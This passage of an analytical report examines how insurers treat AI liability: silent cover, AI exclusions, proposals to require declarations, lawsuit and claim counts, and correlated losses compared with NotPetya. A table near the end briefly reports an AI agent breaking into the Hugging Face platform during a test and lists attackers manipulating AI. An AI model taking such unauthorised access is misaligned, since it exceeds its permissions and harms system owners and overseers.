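- **A mixed lawsuit can still trigger the duty to defend.** If the injured customer blames both the AI design and careless assembly, the insurer generally has to defend the whole suit, because the policy may cover part of it.
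- **Older policies may still apply.** If the chair collapsed in 2025 and the customer sues in 2027, the furniture maker can claim on its 2025 policy, even if the insurer added an AI exclusion in 2026.

The argument that an exclusion "swallows" the policy's cover should work better against Berkley's wording than against ISO's narrower form, CG 40 48, which leaves all cover for bodily injury and property damage intact. Courts have also enforced clear exclusions, including against Home Depot.

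Courts sometimes treat a new exclusion as evidence that earlier policies covered the risk, since otherwise the insurer would not have needed to add it. The insurer can answer that it was only clarifying what it had always meant, which is how Rough Notes explained ISO's 2004 exclusion of lost data.

### Why competition may keep exclusions off policies

An insurer that adds an exclusion risks losing customers, particularly when prices are falling and rivals want the business. Suppose the insurer makes $50 a year on each small manufacturer's policy after paying claims, and expects about $5 of those claims to come from AI. Excluding AI raises its profit to $55 a customer, but the insurer is worse off if more than one customer in eleven leaves because of the exclusion.

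If the insurer instead expects $100 of AI claims per customer, excluding AI raises its profit per customer from $50 to $150. It could then lose almost two-thirds of its customers and still earn more than before. Competition therefore discourages exclusions most when insurers expect AI claims to be small. John Doyle of Marsh described claims activity in October 2026 as "very limited", which may be why some insurers have filed exclusions without using them.

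Griffin expects this to change after a company without adequate cover suffers a large, visible AI loss and tries to claim on every policy it has. He thinks underwriters will then add exclusions, as they did after NotPetya.

Joe Lam of Verisk said in American Banker's *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings* that some insurers had the experts to keep covering AI under general liability, while others would decide they did not and adopt the exclusion. In June 2026, CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines.

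The evidence that prices are falling is much stronger for cyber insurance than for general liability, where rising court awards push premiums up despite competition. If general liability insurers need to raise prices anyway, they may worry less about annoying customers.

Competition also helps some customers more than others. Haynes Boone advises businesses to negotiate exclusions at renewal, but says the result can depend on how important the customer is to the insurer. A manufacturer with a $2 million premium can expect its insurer to seriously consider a request for better wording, while the furniture maker may have to accept the standard form or find another insurer.

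### The Geneva Association's table

CSIS says people generally agree that today's business policies cover AI. But it also counts 90 of the 112 cells in the Geneva Association's table as exclusions and calls the table "a map of what is not covered," which seems hard to reconcile with the first claim.

The rows of the table, which comes from Jia and colleagues, run from defamation and bodily injury to product recall and autonomous weapons. The columns are for media, technology E&O, product, general, intellectual property, cyber, D&O and employment insurance. Each cell rates cover as available, limited, or "excluded, unless customised contingent liability added". CSIS gives these examples of where a business could find cover:

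| AI-related loss | Policy that covers it |
|---|---|
| Bodily injury or damage to tangible property | Product liability and general liability |
| Privacy or security breach | Standalone cyber |
| Discrimination by a hiring tool | Employment practices |
| Patent infringement | Specialist intellectual property |
| Loss of financial assets | A separate crime policy, which is not one of the eight |

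Most of the exclusions in the table have little to do with AI. If a competitor sues the furniture maker for copying a patented folding chair, the furniture maker's general liability policy won't pay, whether a person or an AI tool designed the copy. The ABA Journal notes that policies almost always exclude patent claims unless the business buys separate intellectual property insurance. The patent row alone can therefore add seven exclusions to the count without insurers having removed any cover because of AI.

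Counting cells makes even excellent insurance look bad. If a company's eight policies covered each of the 14 risks exactly once, it would have no gaps, but its table would have 14 cells with cover and 98 with exclusions, eight more exclusions than the real table.

A better test is whether any policy covers a given risk. CSIS says some AI risks are excluded in every column of the table, and those could be real gaps. But the table has no column for crime insurance or for property insurance, which bore most of the NotPetya losses, so a risk excluded in all eight columns may still be insurable under another type of policy.

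Griffin and the Geneva Association can therefore both be sincere. Griffin is asking whether a company with several policies could claim on at least one of them. The table shows whether it could claim on each policy separately, and the answer will usually be no because insurers divide risks between policies. Griffin can still be wrong about a particular customer, because many small firms don't buy all eight policies.

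The table also has no category for silent cover, which is mostly what Griffin and Abraham and Sharkey discuss. Jia and colleagues adapted it from Aon's 2023 fact sheet for businesses, *Artificial Intelligence Insurance Issues*. Aon explained there that a policy can cover AI expressly, exclude it or be silent, but its table rated cover only as available, limited or excluded. Aon described these ratings as "common coverage starting points" that varied with each risk. It drew up the original table two years before ISO published its AI exclusions, so the table cannot show how those exclusions changed cover.

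*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, and rates each combination as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position. It found that older kinds of policy still have silent exposure where AI is the instrument of a loss rather than its legal cause, which fits the view that AI is often a new means of causing familiar harms. It also found that insurers expressly cover some AI risks and exclude others.

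Leung and colleagues relied mainly on what insurers say publicly, so their ratings do not predict whether an insurer would pay a particular claim. They marked some doubtful cases as silent, which could make silent cover look more common than it is. Their list of older policies leaves out general liability, which appears in the study only through the new exclusions. The study is therefore better evidence for Griffin's claims about cyber and professional insurance than for claims about general liability, the policy the furniture maker is most likely to have.

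### The insurers' reply

Insurers can accept almost all of this and still want exclusions. If existing policies already cover AI, insurers are responsible for losses they never counted when setting premiums. Lam told Insurance Journal that an insurer must be willing to accept the exposure "for the premium that is being collected." Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, sees a probable growing gap between what general liability insurers intend to cover and what their wording covers. Lyons calls the exclusions a rational response to real uncertainty but expects them to cause disputes.

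Insurers can still underprice a familiar kind of harm. If the number of car crashes doubled next year, motor insurers would lose a great deal of money, even though car crashes are familiar. Studer's description of AI as an evolution of existing risks may be right about the type of harm, but it doesn't establish how many claims an insurer should expect. The legal argument that a policy covers AI also doesn't show that the premium is high enough.

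An insurer can also correct underpricing by raising premiums. If AI causes a few more slogan disputes and collapsed chairs each year, the insurer can eventually charge for them without knowing which claims involved AI. This works less well if one faulty model causes thousands of claims at once, because the insurer must pay them before it can raise prices.

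## The case for requiring insurers to declare whether AI is covered

Suppose the furniture maker's general liability policy comes up for renewal with no AI exclusion, and the owner asks whether it would cover liability for a chair that an AI tool helped design. An honest insurance agent would say that it probably would, but that nobody can be sure until there is a claim. Some policy researchers, and some companies that sell AI insurance, think this uncertainty is the main problem. They agree with insurers that staying silent about cyber was a mistake, but they think blanket exclusion is the wrong response, because it leaves customers without cover and insurers learn nothing about the risk. They want insurers to state in advance whether their policies cover AI.

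### RAND's three groups of insurers

The best evidence on how common silence is comes from the RAND study, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared on 16 September 2026. Romanosky and Robinson read forms that insurers had submitted through SERFF, the states' electronic filing system, along with databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuit records and state AI laws. Hinton reports that they found three groups of insurers:

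- **Insurers that exclude AI.** Romanosky and Robinson identified these directly from filings in the admitted market. The group includes users of ISO's forms and of much broader wording such as Berkley's.
- **Insurers that expressly cover some AI losses.** Munich Re covers companies that build or use AI against models that underperform, invent facts or produce biased content. AXA XL has an endorsement for firms developing their own AI applications, which covers tampering with training data and breaches of the EU's AI Act. Specialists such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sell standalone policies.
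- **Insurers that are silent.** Their policies neither confirm nor exclude cover for AI. This is the largest group.

An insurer can be in different groups for different kinds of policy. For instance, it might exclude AI from D&O insurance but not mention it in general liability policies.

The size of the silent group is uncertain because Romanosky and Robinson inferred it by elimination. An insurer that excludes AI only in surplus lines policies would appear silent because it doesn't have to file the forms for those policies. An insurer such as AIG, which has permission to exclude AI but no current plans to do so, would appear to exclude it even though its customers' policies may still be silent. Although a study of filings can describe the market, the furniture maker can't use one to find out what its own policy covers.

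RAND concludes that silence keeps cover possible but makes disputes more likely. One reason is that the causes of loss in the study, which include model errors, security flaws, copyright violations, fraud and misconduct by managers, fall under several different policies. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, gives the example of Arup, an engineering firm that lost about $25 million in 2024 after deepfake video calls persuaded an employee to transfer money. A claim for such a loss could involve crime insurance, cyber insurance or separate cover for tricked employees, and the insurers could argue over whether the employee made the transfer voluntarily.

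### What the Meta ruling says about silence

CSIS cites Meta's dispute with its general liability insurers as an example of what happens when someone tests a silent policy in court. Meta wanted the insurers to pay for its defence against thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram harm children. The insurers included units of Hartford and Chubb, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Loses Bid for Insurance in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2026). On 27 February 2026, Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court ruled that the insurers did not have to pay.

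Rennie applied California law and held that Meta's intentional design and operation of its platforms was not an accident, and so not an "occurrence" under the policies (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend*, 2026). The ruling applied even to claims the plaintiffs described as negligence (Reed Smith, *Insurance coverage fallout in the wake of social media addiction ruling*). A month later, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for millions of dollars in one of the addiction cases.

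Malone and O'Neill (2026), in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, call the Meta ruling potentially troubling for policyholders. Their firm, Anderson Kill, represents policyholders, but the concern is reasonable because an allegation of negligence was not enough to trigger the duty to defend.

Meta's case supports a declaration rule less than CSIS suggests. Meta lost because its policies explicitly required an accident. If the insurers had declared years earlier that they covered social media, or AI, Meta would still have had to show that the lawsuits alleged an accident. A declaration would have helped only if it had also addressed lawsuits over deliberate design.

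The ruling probably matters most for companies that make chatbots. OpenAI, for example, faces a suit from the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. If plaintiffs allege that a company deliberately designed a chatbot to keep people talking, its insurer could use Rennie's reasoning. The furniture maker's case is different because nobody would allege that it meant to design a chair that collapses. An insurer could argue that the firm deliberately chose to use an AI tool, but it also deliberately chose its timber and glue. General liability insurance would cover very little if every deliberate business decision ruled out an accident.

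The decision came from a trial court and turned on California law, so courts elsewhere may disagree.

### Two proposals for a deadline

CSIS wants the NAIC to form a working group of state regulators, advised by the Treasury and Commerce departments. The group would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be and draw up a national map of what businesses can't insure, which no institution has. It would also set a deadline for insurers to declare, for each kind of policy, whether AI is "affirmatively covered, silently covered, or excluded". CSIS wants the group to start soon because Verisk is considering new exclusions for AI agents, and overly broad wording could carry over into them.

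CSIS modeled its proposal on the rule that Lloyd's introduced for cyber in 2019. Lloyd's required every policy either to cover cyber losses or to exclude them, but CSIS would also let insurers answer "silently covered". If that answer means the insurer accepts that its policy covers AI, the furniture maker could cite it in a dispute. If it means only that the policy doesn't mention AI, the furniture maker could have found that out by reading the policy.

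CSIS says its plan needs no new legislation. That is true of the working group, but the NAIC has no authority over insurers, so each state would have to impose the deadline, and some might need new rules to do so. Lloyd's, by contrast, could instruct the syndicates in its own market.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a report led by AIUC, similarly proposes that regulators encourage or require insurers to end silent AI cover by a set date. CSIS describes this as the same treatment it recommends, but the proposals differ in two ways. Trout and colleagues want to end silence, so an insurer could not meet the deadline by declaring that its policy is silent. They also name British bodies, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Council of Lloyd's, as examples of who should set the date, and ask the NAIC only to collect figures on AI cover, such as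 the number of policies, premiums and loss ratios.

Trout and colleagues give a practical reason for ending silent AI cover. When AI losses are scattered across cyber, D&O, E&O and general liability policies, an insurer's managers can't see how much AI risk it has taken on or which claims AI caused, and nobody at the insurer becomes an expert in those claims. They regard exclusions as a healthy correction of mispriced cover, but point out that an insurer that only excludes AI has left the market without a plan to return.

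They also suggest that reinsurers could require the insurers they cover to track AI risk and use consistent wording. An insurer that depends on reinsurance would find this requirement hard to ignore, and reinsurers could impose it without waiting for 50 state regulators to act.

A declaration that AI is covered could still mislead customers if the policy has large exceptions. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that originate in a failure of the underlying model, so that one faulty model does not lead to thousands of claims. These failures include hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models sometimes produce. Suppose the furniture maker's design tool runs on a big AI company's model, which produces a false strength rating for a joint. The firm could have a policy that expressly covers AI and still not be paid for the collapsed chair.

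### The 90% estimate and the interests behind the proposals

Trout and colleagues write that, as of March 2026, silent cover accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. They credit the figure to another source and show no calculation. They also don't explain whether it is a share of policies, of the most that insurers could have to pay, or of the losses insurers expect, and each of these could give a very different percentage.

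Other evidence in the same report makes any exact figure doubtful. It quotes a view that the people who manage insurers' portfolios "don't know how exposed they are to AI risks" because they don't ask and have no data. A Lloyd's Market Association survey that CSIS cites also found that insurers collect little information on how customers use AI. If insurers can't measure their total exposure, it is hard to see how anyone could calculate what share of it is silent.

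The estimate is still plausible as a rough description. Only a few insurers sell express AI cover, mostly with limits of $50 million or less, so silent cover probably accounts for most of the AI losses that insurers could have to pay. But we can infer little from it about the furniture maker, which uses AI mainly for writing and design and has no AI agent acting for it.

AIUC would gain from an end to silent cover. It sells insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025), and a business that thinks its ordinary policy already covers AI has less reason to buy from AIUC. Rosanes reports that some people in the industry have questioned AIUC's warnings for this reason, and that the report acknowledges the criticism. The lead author, Cristian Trout, was interested in the subject before he joined the company. According to a note in Trout (2026), *Healthy Insurance Markets Will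 Be Critical for AI Governance*, the research was finished before he joined AIUC, and the company did not pay for it.

CSIS's paper also has a funder with an interest in the issue, the non-profit Fathom, and discloses the funding. Fathom developed the idea of independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would check AI systems against risk standards, and the paper recommends that governments license them. Insurers that had to state a position on AI would have more use for such checks. The paper does discuss the main published objection to these organisations, from the law professor Gabriel Weil, who fears that AI companies would shop around for lenient verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

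The agreement among these three studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Romanosky of RAND is a co-author of the AIUC report, as are Weil and Bri Treece of Fathom, and CSIS cites that report in support of its own proposal. The AIUC report also states that most of its co-authors do not necessarily endorse everything in it, so the Anthropic and OpenAI researchers among them, and their employers, may not support a deadline.

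### Schwarcz and Wolff on what cyber insurance failed to do

Supporters of a declaration rule hope that a clear market for AI insurance will also make AI safer, because insurers will reward careful customers. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, argue that people expected the same of cyber insurance and that it didn't happen.

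In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. The theory was that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that used them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff find that it did little to improve policyholders' security, for two main reasons.

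Insurers had poor data on cyberattacks. Companies didn't have to report most kinds of attack, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a bad guide to future ones. The surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. Some may have avoided collecting details of incidents because people suing their customers might obtain the records and use them in court.

Insurers also struggled to judge how secure a customer was. They relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company encrypted its data but not that it had done so properly. Most set prices by a company's revenue and industry. A firm that spent heavily on security could therefore pay about the same as a careless competitor.

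Trout and colleagues are more optimistic about cyber. They point out that insurers now use automated scans to assess a company's security from outside in minutes, which has helped them sell to smaller firms. That answers part of the complaint about questionnaires, but faster assessment doesn't show that customers have fewer breaches. A scan from outside would also reveal little about how the furniture maker checks its AI-designed chairs.

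Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to have the same weaknesses. They propose that regulators require companies to report AI harms and to carry out audits and tests. They note that Congress did not pass a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. CSIS also sees a need for data and proposes a national database, with voluntary reports for routine incidents and mandatory ones for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Given Schwarcz and Wolff's point about lawsuits, the voluntary part seems weaker unless the law protects companies that report.

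Schwarcz and Wolff's argument supports collecting better data much more directly than requiring declarations. A deadline for declarations would reveal which insurers cover AI, but not how often AI causes losses or what prevents them. An insurer could declare that it covers AI, price the cover by revenue and industry, and repeat what they say went wrong with cyber insurance.

### Whether a deadline would produce more exclusions

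An insurer required to either cover or exclude a risk it can't price may well exclude it. CSIS accepts that a declaration rule would lead to some new exclusions, as one did for cyber, but argues that a coverage gap customers can see is better than a hidden one, because visible gaps "generally get priced and filled."

The history of cyber insurance only partly supports that answer. CSIS writes that insurers first clarified their existing policies and a separate cyber market followed, but insurers were selling cyber policies about twenty years before Lloyd's made its members explicitly cover or exclude cyber losses. Most small firms still don't buy cyber insurance, although the exclusions have been visible for years. Trout and colleagues describe today's AI policies as expensive, in short supply and often narrow, so the furniture maker might discover the gap in its coverage and have no affordable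 way to fill it.

Whether customers would be better off depends on how much silent cover is worth now. Suppose the furniture maker faces a $300,000 claim over a collapsed chair, and its silent policy has a 70% chance of paying. The policy is worth an average of $210,000 for that claim. If a deadline forces insurers to choose, a policy that covers AI is worth $300,000 and one that excludes it is worth nothing, so firms like this one gain on average only if more than 70% of their insurers choose to cover AI. If arguing with the insurer over silent wording would cost the firm $30,000 whatever the result, that threshold falls to 60%.

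This calculation leaves out any extra premium for express cover, and what a firm can do with a clear answer. A firm that learns in January that its policy excludes AI can change insurers, buy separate cover or have an engineer check the designs. But the calculation suggests that a deadline would be riskiest for ordinary injury claims, where silent policies are most likely to pay, and most useful where cover is already doubtful. Abraham and Sharkey think silent policies already cover many kinds of AI liability, so they would have good reason to worry about a rule that makes insurers reconsider that cover.

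A deadline would also weaken the competition that now discourages exclusions. If every insurer had to choose by the same date, customers would have fewer silent policies to switch to, so an insurer that excluded AI would lose less business. Rivals could still win customers by explicitly covering AI, and some probably would when prices are falling.

Professional liability insurance offers an early sign of how insurers might choose. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 this market moved from policies that didn't mention AI to ones with either express cover or absolute exclusions, without any regulator setting a deadline. Rosanes doesn't report how many insurers chose each option, which is what a regulator would most need to know before setting a deadline.

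Insurance Insider points out that AI losses fall under so many kinds of policy that writing a single endorsement for all of them is almost impossible. CSIS's idea of a separate declaration for each kind of policy avoids that problem, but insurers would need to write many clauses, and customers would have to read them together to find out what was covered.

Regulators could reduce the danger by limiting what insurers may exclude when they declare. CSIS's working group would consider whether AI exclusions should preserve cover for bodily injury, privacy breaches and employment discrimination. It should settle this before the forms for AI agents arrive. A rule that preserved bodily injury cover would protect the furniture maker against the chair claim while still letting its insurer exclude the slogan claim. State regulators would have to become much stricter to enforce it, since they have approved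 nearly all the AI exclusions they have ruled on.

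## Whether AI losses could match the cyber losses

The case for excluding AI early depends on AI eventually costing insurers roughly what cyber did. Property Claim Services put insurers' losses from NotPetya alone at more than $3 billion. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for AI, so people arguing that the danger is real usually cite counts of lawsuits and incidents.

### Lawsuits and incidents

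The best-known figure comes from Testudo, which found that US lawsuits over generative AI rose 978% from 2021 to 2025. Reports of this figure rarely give the starting number. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) puts the cumulative total at more than 700 between 2020 and 2025. If the 978% is growth in that total, there had been about 65 suits by 2021. If it is growth in annual filings, there were probably only about 30 in 2021. *Gallagher Re: AI Risks Expose Gaps in Insurance Coverage* (2026), a summary on the trade site Captive.com, gives 2020 as the starting year for the same rise, but the starting count would still be a few dozen.

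ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so the earliest suits must concern other systems. A tenfold rise from such a low base doesn't show how much the suits could cost insurers. A total of 700 slip-and-fall claims spread over six years would barely affect a large insurer's results.

Other counts differ widely. Researchers at George Washington University found more than 150 US lawsuits over AI incidents in five years, according to Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*. CSIS cites a Wolfe Research estimate of about 800 AI-related consumer suits in 2025 alone, more than Testudo found in six years. The mix of cases also varies. Patent and copyright claims make up about 23% of Testudo's total, while disputes over intellectual property or training make up 60% of the suits in the database that RAND used. The trackers must define an AI lawsuit differently,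 and an insurer couldn't safely base a price on any of their counts.

In the RAND figures that Hinton gives, 150 of 249 generative AI lawsuits concern alleged violations of intellectual property or improper training by developers. By contrast, 599 of 713 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI (84%) concern misinformation and deepfakes, which are fake images, recordings or videos of real people. Sellers points out in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (2026) that companies that merely use AI, as the furniture maker does, hardly appear in the data.

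Neither count measures insured loss. A lawsuit costs an insurer money only if the defendant has a policy that covers that kind of claim, and most of the suits in the RAND data are against companies that build models. Econofact describes Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors as the largest copyright settlement in history. Anthropic is paying it from its own balance sheet, according to CSIS, so insurers of ordinary businesses won't pay any of it. A large number of suits can also cost insurers very little. Meta faces thousands over social media, and a court has ruled that its general liability insurers don't have to defend it against them.

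Incident counts track insured losses even less closely. A deepfake of a politician may do damage without giving any business a reason to file an insurance claim. The count also treats one fabricated video the same as the $25 million theft from Arup. If Arup had insurance for that theft, it was probably a crime policy. RAND itself warns that nobody has fully confirmed the incidents in these databases.

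CSIS gives amounts for four cases in which it says a system produced false content: C$812 for Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund; $25 million lost by Arup; a $110 million defamation claim against Google; and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It takes the range as evidence that AI has no stable average loss. But these are four different kinds of loss, and insurers would never average them in one policy. The Google figure is the amount the plaintiff is seeking, and Anthropic's settlement concerned how it obtained books to train its models, not false content.

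CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, published a list of AI incidents in Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum's *AI Catastrophe Risk*. The largest award for an injury on the list is a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash in which the driver was using Tesla's driver-assistance system. CG 40 47 probably wouldn't exclude a similar claim, because driver-assistance software probably isn't generative AI under ISO's definition.

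### What insurers have paid

The best evidence on claims is a survey by the broker Gallagher, which Insurance Journal reported in February 2026. One in five of the insurance professionals surveyed said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year, and insurance covered just over half of these. *Gallagher Re: AI Liability Emerging as New Risk Category for Insurance Industry* (2026) describes these as "fully covered", so insurers may have paid part of the others too.

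Roughly one in ten of these professionals may have known of a client whose AI loss was insured, but a broker with 500 clients needed only one such client to answer yes. The published results give no amounts and don't identify the policies that paid, so a crime insurer's payment for a deepfake fraud would count the same as a liability insurer's payment for a collapsed chair. The respondents thought AI claims were most likely under cyber, product liability and employment insurance. Of these, product liability is the one relevant to the furniture maker, because a general liability policy usually includes it.

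There seems to be no named, public case of a general liability insurer paying an AI claim. Insurers may well have paid some, since they settle most claims privately and often have no reason to record that a customer used AI. But they would probably have told their investors if they had paid anything close to the cost of NotPetya.

People in the industry disagree about how much AI is already costing. Trout wrote in January 2026 that mounting AI losses were hitting insurers' balance sheets. John Doyle of Marsh was still describing claims activity as "very limited" in October, and *AI Risk* (2026), from the insurer Allianz, is subtitled "Rising fast, but losses still lag behind". Doyle and Allianz see many claims, so their view probably deserves more weight. But Marsh has a reason to play down AI losses, since it wants insurers to keep covering them.

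### Exclusions before the losses

By the industry's own estimate, NotPetya had already cost it billions when property insurers began introducing their broad cyber exclusions in 2020. Nobody knew of an insured AI loss close to that size when ISO published its AI exclusions in July 2025.

By February, ISO's exclusions had been available for almost two months, and insurers submitted more supporting filings that month than in any other month up to July. Yet the same February article in Insurance Journal reported an expectation that the industry would wait for an "onslaught of claims" to guide its policy wording, as it had with cyber.

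The contrast is weaker for liability insurance, where ISO had acted ahead of large losses before. It excluded liability for lost data in 2004, seven years before hackers broke into Sony's network. But its early data exclusions were narrow, and later ones responded to disputes that had already reached the courts. ISO had few claims to learn from when it wrote its generative AI exclusions, which may be one reason the broadest one applies to every kind of injury and damage that the policy covers.

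Insurers can reasonably review their policies and act before they suffer a loss the size of NotPetya's $3 billion. But those that exclude AI now are relying on a forecast of AI losses, and the size of the NotPetya loss does not make that forecast more accurate.

### Whose losses they are

NotPetya's victims claimed mainly for their own ruined machines and lost sales. The ISO forms don't affect such losses, because general liability insurance covers claims by other people. If an AI scheduling tool fails and the workshop stands idle for a week, the furniture maker would claim on its property or cyber insurance, whether or not its general liability policy excludes AI. An insurer therefore can't use the $3 billion estimate to work out how much it would save by attaching CG 40 47.

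The data-breach cases are a closer match. Sony's customers, patients whose records Portal stored, and Landry's payment processor all sued over exposed data. The three companies asked their liability insurers to defend them, as the furniture maker would over its slogan. These are also the cases whose total cost is unknown.

Liability losses also build up differently. Merck lost 20,000 machines in five minutes and reported the loss the following month. With liability, a flaw that reaches 10,000 companies won't necessarily produce 10,000 claims. If those companies all sell chairs with the same weak joint, most of the chairs may never hurt anyone. Injured customers have to find lawyers and show who was at fault, and some will settle for little or lose.

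Laux and colleagues, however, expect AI to create a great deal of liability to third parties, because a company's AI system can harm customers even when it has not been attacked and works as designed. They add that a company whose AI harms only itself may have no first-party cover. If they are right, AI losses could be large without resembling NotPetya, and more of them would reach liability insurers than cyber losses did.

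### Why linked losses are different

Insurers worry less about the average cost of AI losses than about many policyholders having losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each has a 1% chance this year of a $100,000 loss from AI. The insurer should expect 100 losses, totaling $10 million.

If the losses are independent, the number of losses will usually be close to 100. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically differ from the average, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 10 losses. At $100,000 each, that is about $1 million. Suppose instead that all 10,000 policyholders rely on one AI model, which either works for everyone or fails for everyone. The insurer pays nothing if it works and $1 billion if it fails. The expected total is still $10 million, but the standard deviation is $1 billion × the square root of 0.01 × 0.99,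 or about $100 million.

Real losses would probably fall between these extremes. The last row of the table is for a case where 90% of the expected cost comes from independent losses and 10% from a shared failure.

| How the losses occur | Expected total | Standard deviation | What the insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $10 million | About $1 million | Nearly always between $7 million and $13 million |
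| All together | $10 million | About $100 million | Nothing in 99 years out of 100, and $1 billion in the other |
| 90% independent, 10% shared | $10 million | About $32 million | About $9 million in most years, and $1 billion more in one year out of 1,000 |

Even a small amount of shared risk makes the insurer's results far more volatile. If it charges only the expected cost of $1,000 a policy, it collects $10 million a year and would need 100 years of premiums to pay for one failure that hit every policyholder. It therefore has to hold a lot of capital or buy reinsurance, and both cost money every year.

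Past claims are also a poor guide to the risk of shared losses. If all the losses occur together, the insurer has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a claim. The small number of AI claims so far is therefore good evidence that independent losses are still modest, but almost no evidence about shared ones. An insurer could accept everything Doyle says about claims and still be right to worry about shared losses.

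Kevin Kalinich of Aon thinks insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims, according to The Decoder. The total would depend on the size of each claim. At $300,000 each, 1,000 claims would cost $300 million, which is less than the single loss Kalinich considers manageable. Ten thousand would cost $3 billion, close to the estimate for NotPetya. If each of those 10,000 claims used up a $1 million limit, the total would be $10 billion.

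Insurers have paid more than $10 billion in claims for single hurricanes, but they charge for hurricane risk, buy reinsurance against it and know which of their customers are in Florida. They have no comparable record of which customers depend on which AI model.

AIUC, which sells AI insurance, has a much larger estimate of about $100 billion for the direct damage an AI catastrophe could cause, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. It thinks the damage could be trillions more if insurers then withdrew cover and businesses and investors pulled back from AI. Even if the $100 billion is right, insurers would pay only part of it. They expected to pay about a third of NotPetya's $10 billion of economic damage, but WannaCry cost them less than 2% of its $4 billion. At those proportions, insurers would pay between about $1.4 billion and $33 billion of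 a $100 billion loss.

### How AI losses could become linked

Romanosky and Robinson of RAND describe several ways in which AI losses at many companies could be linked, which Hinton compares with cyber:

- **Universal attacks.** Attackers exploit the same weakness in many AI systems at once, as they already do with flaws in ordinary software.
- **Dependence on a common model.** Many companies use the same model or cloud provider, so one failure reaches all of them.
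- **More powerful cyberattacks.** AI helps attackers find flaws and write convincing phishing messages, which increases losses of a kind that insurers already know.
- **Legal shock.** A single ruling or enforcement action exposes many companies to claims at once.

More powerful cyberattacks may be the quickest way for AI to cause a loss on the scale of NotPetya. CSIS cites a Gallagher Re analysis in which the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. In July the security firm Sysdig documented a ransomware attack in which a person chose the target and an AI agent did the rest. William Altman of CyberCube told CSIS's readers that this matters to small firms because the expense of paying a team of hackers used to limit "who was worth attacking." But most of the cost would fall on cyber and crime insurance.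 An insurer worried about general liability claims from hacked customers can use ISO's 2023 cyber exclusion and doesn't need a separate one for AI.

Legal shock matters more for general liability, because it needs no technical failure. Suppose a court decides that a business is liable whenever its AI tool reproduces a competitor's slogan, even if nobody at the business had seen the slogan. The furniture maker and thousands of other small firms could then be sued over advertisements they ran years ago. Liability insurers faced similar shocks with asbestos and pollution, but so many businesses adopted AI at about the same time that a single ruling could affect a great many policies.

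CyberCube sorts AI losses into six "event families". The table gives one of its examples for each, all from Laux and colleagues.

| Event family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | Building or using the AI breaks the law, though it hasn't malfunctioned | Authors sued Anthropic for training on pirated books |
| Output generation failure | The AI gives someone bad information, and that person acts on it | Deloitte Australia partly refunded a report costing about A$440,000 that contained invented citations |
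| Automated decision failure | The AI makes a harmful decision or takes a harmful action itself | An OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test |
| AI physical perils | A bad decision by the AI causes physical harm | A robotaxi from Cruise struck and dragged a pedestrian |
| Adversarial exploitation | Attackers use AI or manipulate it | One attacker used AI tools to compromise more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries |
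| Supply chain and dependency failure | A model or a service it needs fails or becomes unavailable | Anthropic's Fable 5 model went offline three days after its release in June 2026 and returned on 1 July |

Laux and colleagues consider the last family among the most likely to affect many companies at once, potentially including every user of a model. They also think failures of a shared AI service still largely fit cyber insurance. For example, businesses that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it for several weeks, and some may have lost money. But the loss of access caused no injuries or libel, so a general liability insurer would have had little to pay, with or without an AI exclusion.

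The chair claim belongs with the physical perils, which include products made defective by an AI design. The worrying case for a general liability insurer combines the two families, with a fault in a shared model leading to injuries at many unrelated companies. CyberCube gives no example of this.

### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

CSIS argues that AI losses and cyber losses accumulate differently. It says cyber losses are "bounded by the IT architecture of individual organizations", because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. It argues that losses from a flawed AI model have no such limit.

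NotPetya contradicts the first half of that claim. The attackers corrupted the updates of one accounting program, and the malware reached companies in at least 64 countries. It spread inside each company's network, as CSIS's argument would suggest, but a common supplier was enough to link the companies' losses.

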